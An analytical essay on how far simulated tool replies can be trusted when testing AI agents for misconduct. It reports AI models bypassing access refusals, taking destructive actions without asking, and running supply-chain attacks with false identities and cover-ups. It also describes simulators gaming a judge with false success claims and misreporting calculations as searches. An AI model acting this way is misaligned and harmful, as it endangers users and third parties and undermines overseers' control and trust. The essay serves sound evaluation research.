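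| Simulator written as code | Stored data that the program changes | Includes the new file, if the code handles uploads correctly |
| Prompted language model | A call history, a state record or both | Includes the new file, if the model has a record of the upload and uses it |
| Model trained to predict tool output | The history of the run | Includes the new file, if the model infers it from the history |

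A fixed, or canned, reply is easy to produce and repeatable, and its content is as accurate as the developer can make it. If an evaluator knows that the agent's account lacks permission, a fixed "permission denied" is more reliable than a language model's guess. But a fixed reply can't reflect anything the agent has done. The developer could prepare one listing for before an upload and another for after it, but this works only if the agent does what the developer expected. *Firefly*'s simulator is less rigid because it can adapt a recorded reply to a new call.

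A simulator written as code keeps its data in a file or database. An upload adds an entry, and a later listing reads it back. The entry isn't lost as the run gets longer, and the same call in the same state returns the same answer. But somebody has to know the real tool's rules and write them into the code. Documentation often omits these rules, especially the conditions under which a call fails.

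Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, automated much of this work while building a benchmark for agents that use personal accounts. The accounts are on services such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, a workplace platform with messaging and calendars. Other researchers couldn't easily repeat tests on those accounts, so the team needed local copies of the tools.

The researchers first connected the real tools to test accounts. Annotators wrote valid calls, and a language model altered them to make them fail, for instance by omitting a required field, using an out-of-range number or combining contradictory arguments. The researchers sent both the valid and the altered calls to the real services and recorded the replies. A language model then used the recordings to write a Python program for each tool, along with a module that loads, searches and changes the account's data. During a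 test, the program answers the agent's calls without the language model. If an agent adds an event to a calendar, for example, the program checks that the calendar exists, stores the event and includes it the next time the agent asks for the calendar's events.

Wang and colleagues tested their programs on 50 recorded interactions with 14 Lark tools, half successful and half failed. A simulator could fail simply because its data lacked a user or calendar from the recording, so they inferred the state before each interaction and restored it. They compared their programs with a baseline built from the documentation alone.

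The programs accepted 23 of the 25 calls that had actually succeeded and rejected 24 of the 25 that had failed, an accuracy of 94%. The baseline's accuracy was 58%. It rejected 13 of the valid calls, often because it had made up restrictions that the real tool did not have, and accepted 8 of the invalid ones. Inventing errors for valid calls was also the most common mistake in SynthTools, so it seems to be a general risk when a simulator has only a specification to work from.

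The 94% refers only to whether a call succeeded or failed, not to whether the text of the replies was identical. On METEOR, a standard measure of how closely two texts agree, the programs' replies scored 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for the baseline. The baseline tended to return generic error messages where Lark has specific codes, and an agent may need the code to work out what went wrong.

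The sample of 50 interactions is small, and the result is consistent with a true accuracy of about 84% to 99%. Restoring the state each time was a fair way to isolate the programs' logic, but it prevented errors from building up over a run and removed the difficulty evaluators face when the earlier state is unknown. The method also requires access to the real service while the programs are being written. It makes more sense for a service that many tests will use than for an internal tool that appears in a single old conversation.

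### Models trained to predict tool output

Another approach is to train a language model specifically to predict what a tool will return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents two such models, which the Qwen team trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, code repositories, search engines and MCP tools. At each step, the model predicts the next reply from a description of the environment and everything the agent has done and read so far, including its latest action.

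The model has no separate database, so it must infer the effects of earlier actions from the history. It can sometimes do this over several steps. In one example, the agent requested data from a local web server and passed the result to a program that formats it. The model inferred that the server had never started because software it needed was missing, so the request would return nothing and the formatting program would report a particular error. A simulator that used only the latest command might have returned formatted data.

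To measure accuracy, the team collected 2,170 samples of agents acting in real environments. A language model compared each predicted reply with the real one and graded it from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Format measures whether the reply follows the tool's conventions. Factuality measures whether its statements are correct, and consistency measures whether it agrees with itself and with earlier steps. Realism measures whether it matches the environment's typical behaviour and style. Quality measures whether it includes everything important and is close in length to the real reply.

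The judge required an exact match only for anything that followed from the agent's own actions, such as the result of a calculation. Process numbers and timestamps had to be in the right format and range. Things that existed before the run began, such as installed software versions or the contents of files the agent had not created, only had to be plausible.

This is a reasonable way to grade a simulator that has never seen the particular machine, but it doesn't penalize some of the errors that matter most when an evaluator is trying to predict what an agent will do. In the report-job example, the configuration file existed before the agent started. A simulator could make up a plausible but wrong destination for the reports and still satisfy this rule, and the agent might then send a confidential file there.

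The larger of the two models scored 58.71 out of 100, up from 54.74 for the model it was trained from and just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. These scores are average grades on a rescaled range, so 58.71 doesn't mean that 59% of the replies were correct. Three different judges ranked the simulators in almost the same order, but some gave higher scores than others, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

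All three judges scored the simulators highest on format and consistency and lowest on factuality. The best score also varied by type of tool, from 70.10 for MCP tools and 68.49 for work in code repositories to only 37.82 for search. A program's output often follows from files and commands the model has already seen, but the conversation history seldom determines what a search engine will return.

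Training a simulator against a judge also created a risk. The Qwen models learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to their predictions because the judge rewarded such phrases. The team countered this with exact checks and other measures. If a simulator used for evaluation kept this habit, the agent would read false confirmations that its actions had worked.

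### Why replies that train agents well may still be inaccurate

Much of the interest in tool simulators comes from training, where they have clearly helped. In Simia, a method developed by Li and colleagues, a language model writes complete practice runs, including the tool replies, without access to the real tools. Training on these runs raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on a benchmark of airline and retail customer service from 36.9 to 58.9. The benchmark's tools were real programs, so some of what the model learned from the simulated runs carried over to real tools.

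A second experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward when it succeeds. One agent practised office tasks with the benchmark's real tools. Another practised with replies simulated by o4-mini, an older OpenAI model that also decided whether the agent had succeeded. The agent trained on simulated replies did better. It completed 64.7% of tasks that involved two applications and 34.5% of those that involved three, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% for the agent trained with the real tools.

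The researchers attribute this to the simulator being more helpful than the real environment. In one case, when an agent made a scheduling mistake, the real tool returned a short, fixed failure message. The simulator returned an explanation that the event overlapped with a lunch break, which let the agent correct its plan and earn the reward. The added detail made the simulated reply useful, but it would be an error in an evaluation, because an agent that recovers with such a hint may fail when it gets only the short message.

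*Qwen-AgentWorld* goes further by deliberately making simulated environments differ from real ones. In one experiment, the simulator answered web searches with facts about fictional worlds, so that the agent couldn't rely on what it already knew. Although these replies were false in the real world, training on them raised a smaller agent's score on a real search benchmark from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent in a comparison run with a live search engine reached 45.6.

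The two agents also came to differ in how often they opened full pages, which both initially did 2.5 times per task. The simulator had instructions to give incomplete information in its search results, so its agent learned to open pages more often, reaching 4.0 times per task. The live engine's short results often contained enough information, and the agent trained on it dropped to 1.5. An evaluator who used the same simulator would probably overestimate how many pages an agent opens in deployment.

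Training an agent on simulated replies doesn't always improve it. With MCP tools, training on the Qwen simulator without detailed instructions lowered the agent's score on one benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5. When the team gave the simulator a fuller account of the state and told it which difficulties to introduce, the score rose to 36.1. The team concluded that the simulator needs a sufficiently detailed initial state. But part of the improvement came from errors and incomplete replies that the team had added to expose the agent's weaknesses, so a higher score after training doesn't measure how closely the replies resembled those of real tools.

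Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may introduce biases that differ from real deployments. For training, this matters only if it makes the finished agent worse, which developers can check by testing the agent on real tools. An evaluator who can't use the real tools has no such check. Suppose a simulator answers the status query in the report-job example with "permission denied: ask the owner of the reports folder for access". That reply could teach an agent a good habit during training, but in a test it would also give the agent its next step, so the evaluator would not find out whether the agent would have asked anyone after the real service's two-word reply.

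## When does an invented reply lead an agent where it would not go in deployment?

An invented reply can differ from the real one without affecting the test. If the real status service in the report-job example would have returned the same message with a different timestamp, the agent would almost certainly take the same next step. An invented reply misleads the agent only if it makes the agent act differently than the real reply would have. From then on, the run records the agent's behavior in a situation it would not have met in deployment.

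Suppose the real service would return "permission denied", but the simulator returns "healthy" with a storage address. The agent uploads last night's report to that address, which it would never have had in deployment. If the report is confidential and the address is outside the company, a grader may record a serious leak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists uploading sensitive data to unapproved services among its examples of severe misalignment.

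The same reply also hides what the agent would have done if its request had been refused. A careful agent would have asked its user, but a less careful one might have looked for another account's password. One wrong reply can therefore cause misconduct that would not happen in deployment and also prevent some that would. These errors could happen to cancel out, so that the test counts the right number of bad runs but misidentifies which runs they are.

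The table gives five ways in which an invented reply can mislead an agent.

| Misleading reply | Example in the report job | What the test may add | What the test may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success where the real system would refuse | "healthy" in place of "permission denied" | An upload | A search for another way in |
| Failure where the real system would succeed | "permission denied" in place of "healthy" | A search for another way in | A careless upload |
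| Something that does not exist | A folder listing that includes a password file | Use of the password | What the agent does without one |
| Contradiction of an earlier reply | A successful upload, then a listing without the file | A second upload | How the agent would have finished the job |
| Reply shaped by the purpose of the test | A status message that recommends a public storage site | Use of that site | What the agent does without the suggestion |

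### False successes

If an invented reply reports success where the real system would have blocked the agent, it could hide how the agent reacts to being blocked. OpenAI's card includes a test of that reaction. An agent working in a professional setting has just met a barrier, such as an access-denied error or a content restriction, and is supposed to respect it. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%.

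These rates don't apply to ordinary use. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the controls that surround its deployed models. But if a simulator had answered the original calls with "success", the models would have met no barrier and used none of these workarounds. The false replies would also have removed more misconduct from the record of GPT-5.6 Sol, the less careful model, than from Astra's.

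Even when a simulator correctly predicts a refusal, the wording of that refusal may affect the agent. In a related test, the refusal came from Auto-review, a second model that checks some of Codex's commands before they run, and it included an instruction to avoid similar actions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past this refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The two tests used different tasks, so the wording can't explain the whole gap between 64% in the other test and 5% in this one. But if a simulator writes a firm, detailed refusal where the real service returns two words, the agent may look more obedient than it is.

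### False failures

The SynthTools stress test showed that simulators often reject valid calls. In the report job, the agent might receive "permission denied" even though an administrator had given its account access the day before.

One of the severe cases in OpenAI's card occurred in OpenAI's simulation of Astra's internal coding work, where the tool simulator could also run code to inform its replies. A user asked Astra to add fake users to a workspace for testing. The normal route rejected the request, and Astra then used an administrative connection to create the memberships directly in the database, without asking the user.

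In its description, OpenAI does not say whether the real service would have rejected the request. If it would have, the run shows misconduct that could well have happened in deployment. If not, the run still shows that Astra chose to bypass an access control, but only after a rejection it would not have met in deployment. An evaluator who counted the run towards a forecast would then overestimate how often such bypasses happen.

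A false failure can also make an agent look safer than it is. If the reply is "permission denied", the report-job agent might ask its user for help, and a grader would record that as caution. If the service worked, the same agent might upload the report without checking who can read the destination. An evaluator testing how the agent handles confidential files needs the status query to succeed whenever the real one would.

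### Things that do not exist

When an agent asks for the contents of a folder that the state record doesn't cover, the simulator has to make up some file names. Suppose one of them suggests a file of database passwords, though the real server has no such file. When the agent opens it, the simulator invents a password. The agent then tries the password, and the simulator accepts it, consistent with the two earlier replies in its history.

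The simulator's consistency makes the error worse here, though it is normally useful. If the simulator had not kept track of the file it invented, it would have returned "not found" and ended the detour. Instead, it bases later replies on that file, and the run ends with unauthorised access to a database that the agent could not have entered in deployment.

Omissions can mislead in the same way. The real folder might contain a notice that reports must not leave the company. If nobody gave the simulator this information, the agent can't read the notice, and a grader can't tell whether the agent would have obeyed it.

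Invented addresses carry a further risk when some of the agent's tools run for real, as tools left off the list do in ADK's simulator. A plausible invented web address may belong to somebody, and if a real tool sends a file there, the test leaks the file to them.

### Contradictions

If a simulator confirms that a report was uploaded but later replies as if the file were missing, the agent may upload it again or tell its user that the storage service loses files. A grader might mark the second upload as careless, although repeating a lost upload is sensible. The contradiction may also make the agent suspect that its tools are not real.

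Contradictions between replies are easier to find than the other errors, because both replies are in the record of the run. A program or a second model can search that record for files that appear and vanish without cause. A false report that a service is "healthy" contradicts nothing in the record, so an evaluator can recognise it only by knowing what the real service would have returned.

### Replies that fit the test too well

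A real status service receives only a query. A language model that simulates the service may also receive the agent's task, the earlier conversation and a description of what the evaluator is testing. If that description mentions leaks of confidential data, the simulator may put salaries in the report and have the status message recommend a public storage site. Either detail could occur on a real system, but if the simulator supplies both in run after run, the agent is steered toward a leak far more often than it would be in deployment.

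This can happen even if the simulator isn't told the purpose of the test. Suppose the agent guesses a password, and the state record doesn't contain the right one. A real server would almost certainly reject the guess, but the simulator has to make up a result. Since it is a language model and generates likely text, it may let the agent in because stories about guessed passwords often continue that way.

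Some evaluators deliberately tempt agents to misbehave. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task with no internet connection but with a simulated message board, filled with posts urging them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. It revised the test repeatedly to elicit bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the improper instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of samples and followed the instructions in none.

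A test that deliberately applies pressure can reveal a tendency that an agent rarely shows in ordinary use, and its designers know how much pressure they applied. When a simulator adds pressure that the evaluator didn't request, the evaluator may mistake the result for an estimate of normal behaviour.

### How far small errors can carry a run

A simulator may get almost every reply right and still produce runs that end differently from real ones. A standard argument from probability theory gives an upper bound on the difference.

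An agent's history is everything it has done and read so far. For any history, the real tool could return various replies to the next call, each with some probability, because a real service sometimes times out. The simulator has its own probability for each reply. The total variation distance between these two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no reply could come from both.

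For example, suppose the probabilities for the status query are as follows.

| Reply | Real service | Simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "permission denied" | 95% | 93% | 2 points |
| "timed out" | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| "healthy" | 0% | 2% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 4 points, and the distance is half of that, 2%. This is also the largest gap between the two in the probability of any reply or group of replies.

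Now let *e* be a distance that the simulator never exceeds, whatever the history, and let *T* be the number of calls in the run. The limit follows in four steps:

1. Imagine the same agent in a real run and a simulated run, with the same random choices in both. As long as it has read the same replies, it makes the same next call.
2. After any shared history, it is possible to pair the real and simulated replies so that they are identical with probability at least 1 − *e*. In the example, 93% of cases pair two denials and 5% pair two timeouts, which makes 98%.
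3. The two runs therefore stay identical for all *T* calls with probability at least (1 − *e*)^*T*.
4. If the runs are identical, an outcome such as an upload happens in both or in neither. The probability of any outcome can therefore differ between real and simulated runs by at most 1 − (1 − *e*)^*T*.

The limit grows quickly with the length of the run.

| Largest distance per reply (*e*) | 5 calls | 20 calls | 100 calls |
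|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 points | 33 points | 87 points |
| 0.1% | 0.5 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| 0.01% | 0.05 points | 0.2 points | 1 point |

A simulator that is within 2% of the real tool on every call could therefore, in principle, produce an upload in 87% of runs of 100 calls when the real rate is zero. If it is within 0.1% on every call, the error in the upload rate is at most about 10 percentage points. That may be good enough for an outcome that occurs in half of all runs, but it is too large to measure misconduct that occurs in one run in a thousand. To guarantee an error below half of that rate over 100 calls, the simulator would have to stay within about five in a million on every call.

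These figures describe the worst case, which requires an agent that behaves strangely. With the simulator in the example, an agent that uploads a file as soon as it reads "healthy" would do so in 87% of runs if it queried the status service 100 times, but in only 2% if it queried once.

In practice, many wrong details don't change what the agent does. If a simulator always writes the date in the wrong format, none of its replies can match a real one, so the distance is 1 on every call and the limit is 100%. Yet the agent may behave just as it would in deployment. The agent corrects other errors as it works, for instance when a wrong file size leads it to open the file and read its true contents. The limit therefore poorly predicts how much simulated runs differ from real ones, and evaluators have to measure that separately.

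The limit also holds only if *e* covers the worst reply in the run, not just the average one. If a simulator fails to record that an upload replaced yesterday's file, its replies may still match the real ones for 50 calls. When the agent then opens that file, the distance can jump from almost 0 to almost 1. An evaluator also cannot set *e* to 6% for a simulator with 94% correct replies, because the judges who produced such figures accepted any reply that fitted the specification and the state record.

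Only invented replies count towards *T*, provided that the other tools start from the right state. If real programs inside the test environment answer 95 of 100 calls and a simulator accurate to within 2% answers the other five, the limit falls from 87 points to about 10.

### Divergence that the evaluator can and cannot see

By this measure, blocking is the least accurate way to answer a call. If the real service would have responded normally, a block always differs from the real reply, and the run usually diverges from deployment at the first external request. But the evaluator knows where the run diverges. In the report job, the agent's decision to query the status service after reading the configuration file is still good evidence about deployment. Everything after the block is evidence about how the agent handles an outage.

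With invented replies, a run may go much further than with blocked requests before it diverges from what would happen in deployment, or it may never diverge. If it does, the record doesn't show where. If the simulator answers 40 calls and misleads the agent on the 23rd, the record looks the same before and after the error. The harness can label every invented reply, but the labels only show where an error could be. To find the error, the evaluator would need the true reply, and the simulator was used because that reply wasn't available.

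How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the evaluator is looking for ways an agent might fail, people can review the worrying runs and discard those that rest on an impossible reply. If the evaluator wants to know how often a failure will happen, people would also need to check the runs where nothing seems to have gone wrong, because a false success may have removed an obstacle that the agent would have worked around. Few evaluators have time to read thousands of such runs.

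### What ToolEmu measured

An early attempt to check simulated failures against reality shows the same gap. ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, used GPT-4 to simulate 36 sets of tools in 144 test cases where a mistake could do serious harm. Its ordinary emulator was meant to return realistic replies. Its adversarial emulator also received a description of what could go wrong in the test case, and used it to create situations where a careless agent was more likely to cause harm. Another language model graded the runs.

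The researchers then had people review a sample of the runs to judge whether the simulated replies were realistic and whether the agent had really failed. They found that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be valid in the real world. Invented replies don't account for all of the remaining 31.2%, because the grader also made mistakes. The researchers also reproduced most of a small set of simulated command-line failures on a real terminal.

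This was a good result for a system that needed no working copies of the tools, and a reasonable argument for using simulators to search for problems. But the figure covers only failures that ToolEmu found. If it flags 100 failures and 69 are valid, the score is the same whether deployment would produce 70 different failures or 700. Reviewers who read the flagged runs cannot notice a failure that the emulator never gave the agent a chance to make.

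"Valid" also means that a failure could happen, not that it would happen often. The adversarial emulator was built to make failures more frequent, so its failure rates don't predict how often agents would fail in deployment. The emulator and the agents were 2023 models, so the 68.8% figure shouldn't be applied to current systems, which may be better or worse at producing valid failures.

### The same kind of attack, live and simulated

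The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has seen similar misconduct both on the live internet, in the case mentioned earlier, and in full simulation.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. The agents had to break into the range and had internet access to download tools. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

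In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. This is a form of supply-chain attack, which targets software that others will use. The agent created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI then built a simulated test based on such cases. According to OpenAI's card, agents faced a difficult cybersecurity task in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models supplied every tool reply, and the agents could not reach any real system. Astra created false identities and wrote malicious contributions to simulated projects, after first making honest ones to win the developers' trust.

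The published figures for Astra don't agree. OpenAI's card, from early September, reports such behaviour in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%, when the instructions did not mention the internet. AISI published its own account on 28 September, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI found completed attacks in 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Neither the card nor the news article explains the difference, which could come from different scenarios or a different way of counting. AISI's own summary also reports that Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models.

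| | Live internet | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into one of two cyber ranges | Difficult cybersecurity tasks modelled on earlier incidents |
| Source of replies from outside the range | Real websites and real people | Language models |
| Main models | Mythos 5 (43 runs), GPT-5.6 Sol (35 runs) | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 |
| What the evaluators counted | Any unsanctioned action on the internet | Out-of-scope attacks (OpenAI's card) or completed attacks (Help Net Security) |
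| Result | 10 of 122 runs | Astra: 12% or 29.2% |

Comparing the live rate of 8% with either simulated rate does not show that simulation exaggerates misconduct. Astra was not tested in the live runs, and nearly all the live misconduct came from a model that is absent from the simulated results. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both, with a rate of one run in 35 live and 6.3% in simulation. But one run in 35 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%, and the live figure counts any unsanctioned action, while the simulated one counts only completed attacks.

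The instructions also differed between the live and simulated runs. When AISI edited the simulated task to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra's misconduct fell from 60 of 499 samples to 2 of 500. In the live runs, according to OpenAI, the prompt specified which networks the agents could attack but not how they could use the internet. In some of those runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its limits. Small differences in wording could therefore produce a larger gap than the one between the live and simulated rates.

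The live runs were also not independent of one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. If a simulator had started every run from a clean state, later agents would have found no messages, AISI would not have seen this behaviour, and no one reading the simulated runs would have known it was missing.

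Simulated people raise a similar problem. When other users questioned the malicious code in public, the live agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. The real maintainer prevented the attack, but a language model playing the maintainer might have approved the code. The record would then have shown a completed attack and none of the attempts to cover it up. The success rate of simulated attacks depends partly on how easily the simulated developers are fooled, which is one reason to give more weight to what Astra attempted than to what it completed.

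An automated reply also contributed to the simulated attacks. In 81% of the samples, according to OpenAI's card, Astra asked for permission before it acted. Help Net Security reports that it received a standard message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. A person in charge of a real test would presumably have refused, and Astra might have stopped. But some deployed agents run for hours with nobody available to answer, and an uninformative reply like this one may be close to what they would get.

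Neither set of runs shows what Astra would do with real targets. According to OpenAI's card, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. AISI still thinks it possible that Astra would attempt the same conduct outside the simulation, partly because other models had already done so. AISI knew to test for supply-chain attacks because of those incidents, and it says that finding failures no previous model has shown is an open problem.

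## How close to production are replies rebuilt from recorded runs?

A tool simulator has less to invent if it can consult a record of what the real tools returned. In AISI's simulated attacks, language models had to invent every open-source project and developer that the agent dealt with. OpenAI, by contrast, had records of earlier agents doing similar jobs for its employees when it set out to forecast how its coding agents would behave. Its method, deployment simulation, resamples old conversations with a new model, and a tool simulator uses the records of earlier agents to work out the replies.

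Replies rebuilt from recorded runs can look very realistic. It is much harder to show that they are accurate enough to forecast misconduct that occurs in fewer than one run in a thousand, and OpenAI has published little evidence on this.

### Resampling an old conversation

Deployment simulation applies resampling to a large sample of ordinary use. Williams and colleagues pick recent user messages at random from a deployed model's traffic and keep each conversation only up to that message (the prefix). The unreleased candidate model then writes the next turn. Another language model grades that turn for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad turns is the forecast. After release, the researchers can grade real traffic in the same way and see how far off the forecast was.

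A coding agent's turn can include hundreds of calls, and the simulator may have to answer them all, whereas the next turn in an ordinary chat may be one short answer. In the report-job example, the prefix is the user's request. The old agent read "permission denied" and ended its turn by asking for help. The new agent starts again from the request and may choose different calls.

The simulation stops at the end of the turn. If the new agent also asks for help, nobody answers, and the evaluator never sees what the agent would have done if given permission. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates when they simulated several turns, though they describe those experiments as preliminary.

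For coding agents, researchers simulated GPT-5.5 in about 120,000 runs where OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4. They drew the runs at random from those for which they had the full state of the code. If the runs without it relied more on outside systems, the sample is easier to simulate than the company's traffic as a whole.

### Four aids for the simulator

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 with a prompt as the tool simulator. They gave it the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past calls and replies, and read-only access to network services.

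The original run contains every call the old agent made after the same prefix, along with the real replies. If the new agent sends the same status query, the simulator can return the recorded "permission denied". If the new agent asks about a different job on the same service, the simulator can adapt that reply. The recording also shows which services were failing that day, so the simulator can reproduce an outage it could not have predicted from a specification.

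Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original run helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path. Suppose the old agent asked its user for help after the denial, but the new one searches for another account's password. The recording contains no reply to that search, even though misbehaviour that the old agent did not show is the most important kind to forecast.

A container holds a copy of the repository at the version the old agent worked on, including files not yet added to version control. The simulator can run any command there that needs no network or other outside state, and return the real output. In the report job, the configuration file and the effect of editing it would be real. This avoids the errors that language models make when they have to remember changes to files. But the container doesn't hold the access rights on the status service, and a test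 suite that queries a live database would fail in it.

The database holds calls and replies from other conversations. The simulator can search it to see how an internal service's replies are usually structured, including their fields and error codes. The database is a less reliable guide to what a particular reply should say. For example, another employee's agent may have read "healthy" because its account had access, and the simulator could copy that reply for an agent whose account lacked access.

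With read-only access to network services, the simulator can look up facts that no recording contains. It can't determine what would have happened if the agent had uploaded a file, because that would require a real upload. Its lookups also return each service's current state. If an administrator has granted the agent's account access since the original run, a lookup returns "healthy" where the agent would have read "permission denied".

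Together, the aids can give the simulator information from different dates. The code and the original run might show a broken job, while the live service shows that somebody repaired it weeks ago. The simulator must then choose which source to follow, and if it switches sources during the run, the agent receives contradictory replies.

A single reply can determine whether a simulation reproduces a mistake, as a case from internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. According to OpenAI, a user authorised the agent to delete three named virtual machines. The agent did not find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, killed their active processes and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. A simulation could reproduce this mistake only if the simulator reported the three names as missing. If it invented a list that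 included them, the agent would probably delete the right machines, and the run would count as harmless.

### From 11.6% to 49.5%

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared prefix and two versions of the next turn, one from the original run and one from the simulation, in random order. The realism win rate is how often the judge picked the simulated version as the real one. If the judge can't tell the two apart and has to guess, the win rate will be 50%.

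The simulated runs won 11.6% of comparisons without the aids and 49.5% with all four. Each aid the researchers tested seemed to raise the win rate by itself, and the gains seemed to add up. The agents were the same in both conditions, so the rise is good evidence that the aids make tool replies more realistic, but the final level of 49.5% is harder to interpret.

The score reflects differences between the agents as well as between the tools, because GPT-5.4 produced the real run in each pair and GPT-5.5 produced the simulated one. The judge might have rejected a simulated run because GPT-5.5 writes differently, even if every tool reply was correct, or preferred it because GPT-5.5 works more neatly, even if some replies were wrong. Even a perfect tool simulator would therefore not necessarily score 50%.

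The simulator can also copy from the original run, which the judge then compares with the new one. If the simulator's replies steer the new agent back to the old agent's path, the two runs will look more alike, which makes the judge's task harder. In deployment, the new agent might have taken a different path.

The researchers also tuned the simulator against this kind of judge. Over eight rounds, they had agents rewrite the prompts, alternately to raise the simulator's win rate and to make the judge better at spotting simulations. This is a tougher test than tuning against a fixed judge. But GPT-5.4 both wrote the replies and judged them, and a model may miss an implausible detail that it would have written itself. The simulator's win rate of 49.5% means this judge did about as well as guessing, but a different judge might do better.

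### What a win rate can show

A win rate sets a minimum on how much simulated runs differ from real ones. The calculation uses the total variation distance from the discussion of divergence, applied to whole runs instead of single replies. Let *d* be that distance, averaged over the prefixes, and *w* the win rate.

1. A distance of *d* means that the real and simulated runs largely overlap. Each run can be treated as a draw from a common pool with probability 1 − *d*, and from a pool of its own with probability *d*.
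2. If both runs in a pair come from the common pool, no judge can do better than guess, and it will be right half the time.
3. At least one of the two comes from outside the common pool with probability at most 2*d*. In those pairs, even a perfect judge gains only 50 percentage points over guessing.
4. No judge can therefore pick the real run more often than 1/2 + *d*. The actual judge did so with frequency 1 − *w*, so *d* must be at least 1/2 − *w*.

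At a win rate of 11.6%, the distance is at least 0.384. At 42%, the figure OpenAI later reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, it is at least 0.08, so some combination of features appears at least 8 percentage points more often in one kind of run than in the other. At 49.5%, the minimum is 0.005.

There is no corresponding maximum. A judge that chose at random would give every simulator a win rate of 50%, however bad its replies. The win rate would also be 50% if the judge always spotted the simulation in half of the pairs and always preferred it to the real run in the other half, because the two would cancel out even though the judge had responded to a difference in every pair.

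Even a perfect judge can miss a large error in the rate of rare misconduct. Suppose an agent leaks confidential files in 0.5% of real runs but in only 0.1% of simulated ones, and the runs are otherwise identical. The distance is 0.004, so the win rate cannot fall below 49.6%. An evaluator could underestimate the leak rate fivefold despite this nearly perfect score. The judge test is useful for finding replies that look wrong in ordinary runs, but it provides very little evidence about whether a forecast of severe misconduct is right.

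### Simulating a model that is already deployed

Simulating a model on its own recorded traffic removes the difference between the agents. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 and compared the rates of several kinds of misaligned behaviour with those in the real runs. The rates were similar, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars". GPT-5.5 misbehaved more in most categories when simulated on the same traffic, so the simulation could detect a difference between models.

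This is stronger evidence than the win rate because it tests the quantity the forecast predicts. If invented replies had created many false obstacles or temptations, the simulated GPT-5.4 would probably have misbehaved at a different rate from the real one.

But the control tests the simulator under favourable conditions. A model that gets the same request twice will often make many of the same calls, so the simulator can take more of its replies from the original run. A new model is more likely to make calls that aren't in that run, and the simulator then has to invent more replies. The control can reveal a bad simulator, but a good result doesn't guarantee that the simulator will be as accurate for a new model.

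Totals can also match because errors cancel out. For the most serious behaviour, the error bars will be wide because cases are so rare. OpenAI has reported a severe-misconduct rate of about 0.01% for GPT-5.4 in simulated internal coding work. At that rate, 120,000 runs would contain about 12 severe cases, and a count of 12 is consistent with a true rate between about half and 1.75 times the observed rate.

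### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast of a new model's behaviour can be wrong because the test environment differs from production, or because people use the new model for different things than the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes in ChatGPT conversations, where they had forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2. They simulated GPT-5.4 twice, once on prefixes of the GPT-5.2 conversations and once on prefixes of conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment.

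| Error | First rate | Second rate |
|---|---|---|
| Environment error | GPT-5.4 simulated on its own prefixes | GPT-5.4 in production |
| Prefix error | GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2 prefixes | GPT-5.4 simulated on its own prefixes |
| Full forecast error | GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2 prefixes | GPT-5.4 in production |

The researchers express each error as the larger rate divided by the smaller, so forecasts of half and double the true rate both count as twofold errors. The two errors multiply if they push the forecast in the same direction and partly cancel if they push it in opposite directions, so a forecast can turn out right even though the simulation was poor.

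The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the researchers' term for cases where GPT-5.1 did calculations in the browser and presented them as searches. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer forecast.

Most of this error seems to have come from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, their largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, that leaves an environment error of at least eightfold. They suspect the main cause of environment error was sampling the model through different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they say they have since fixed.

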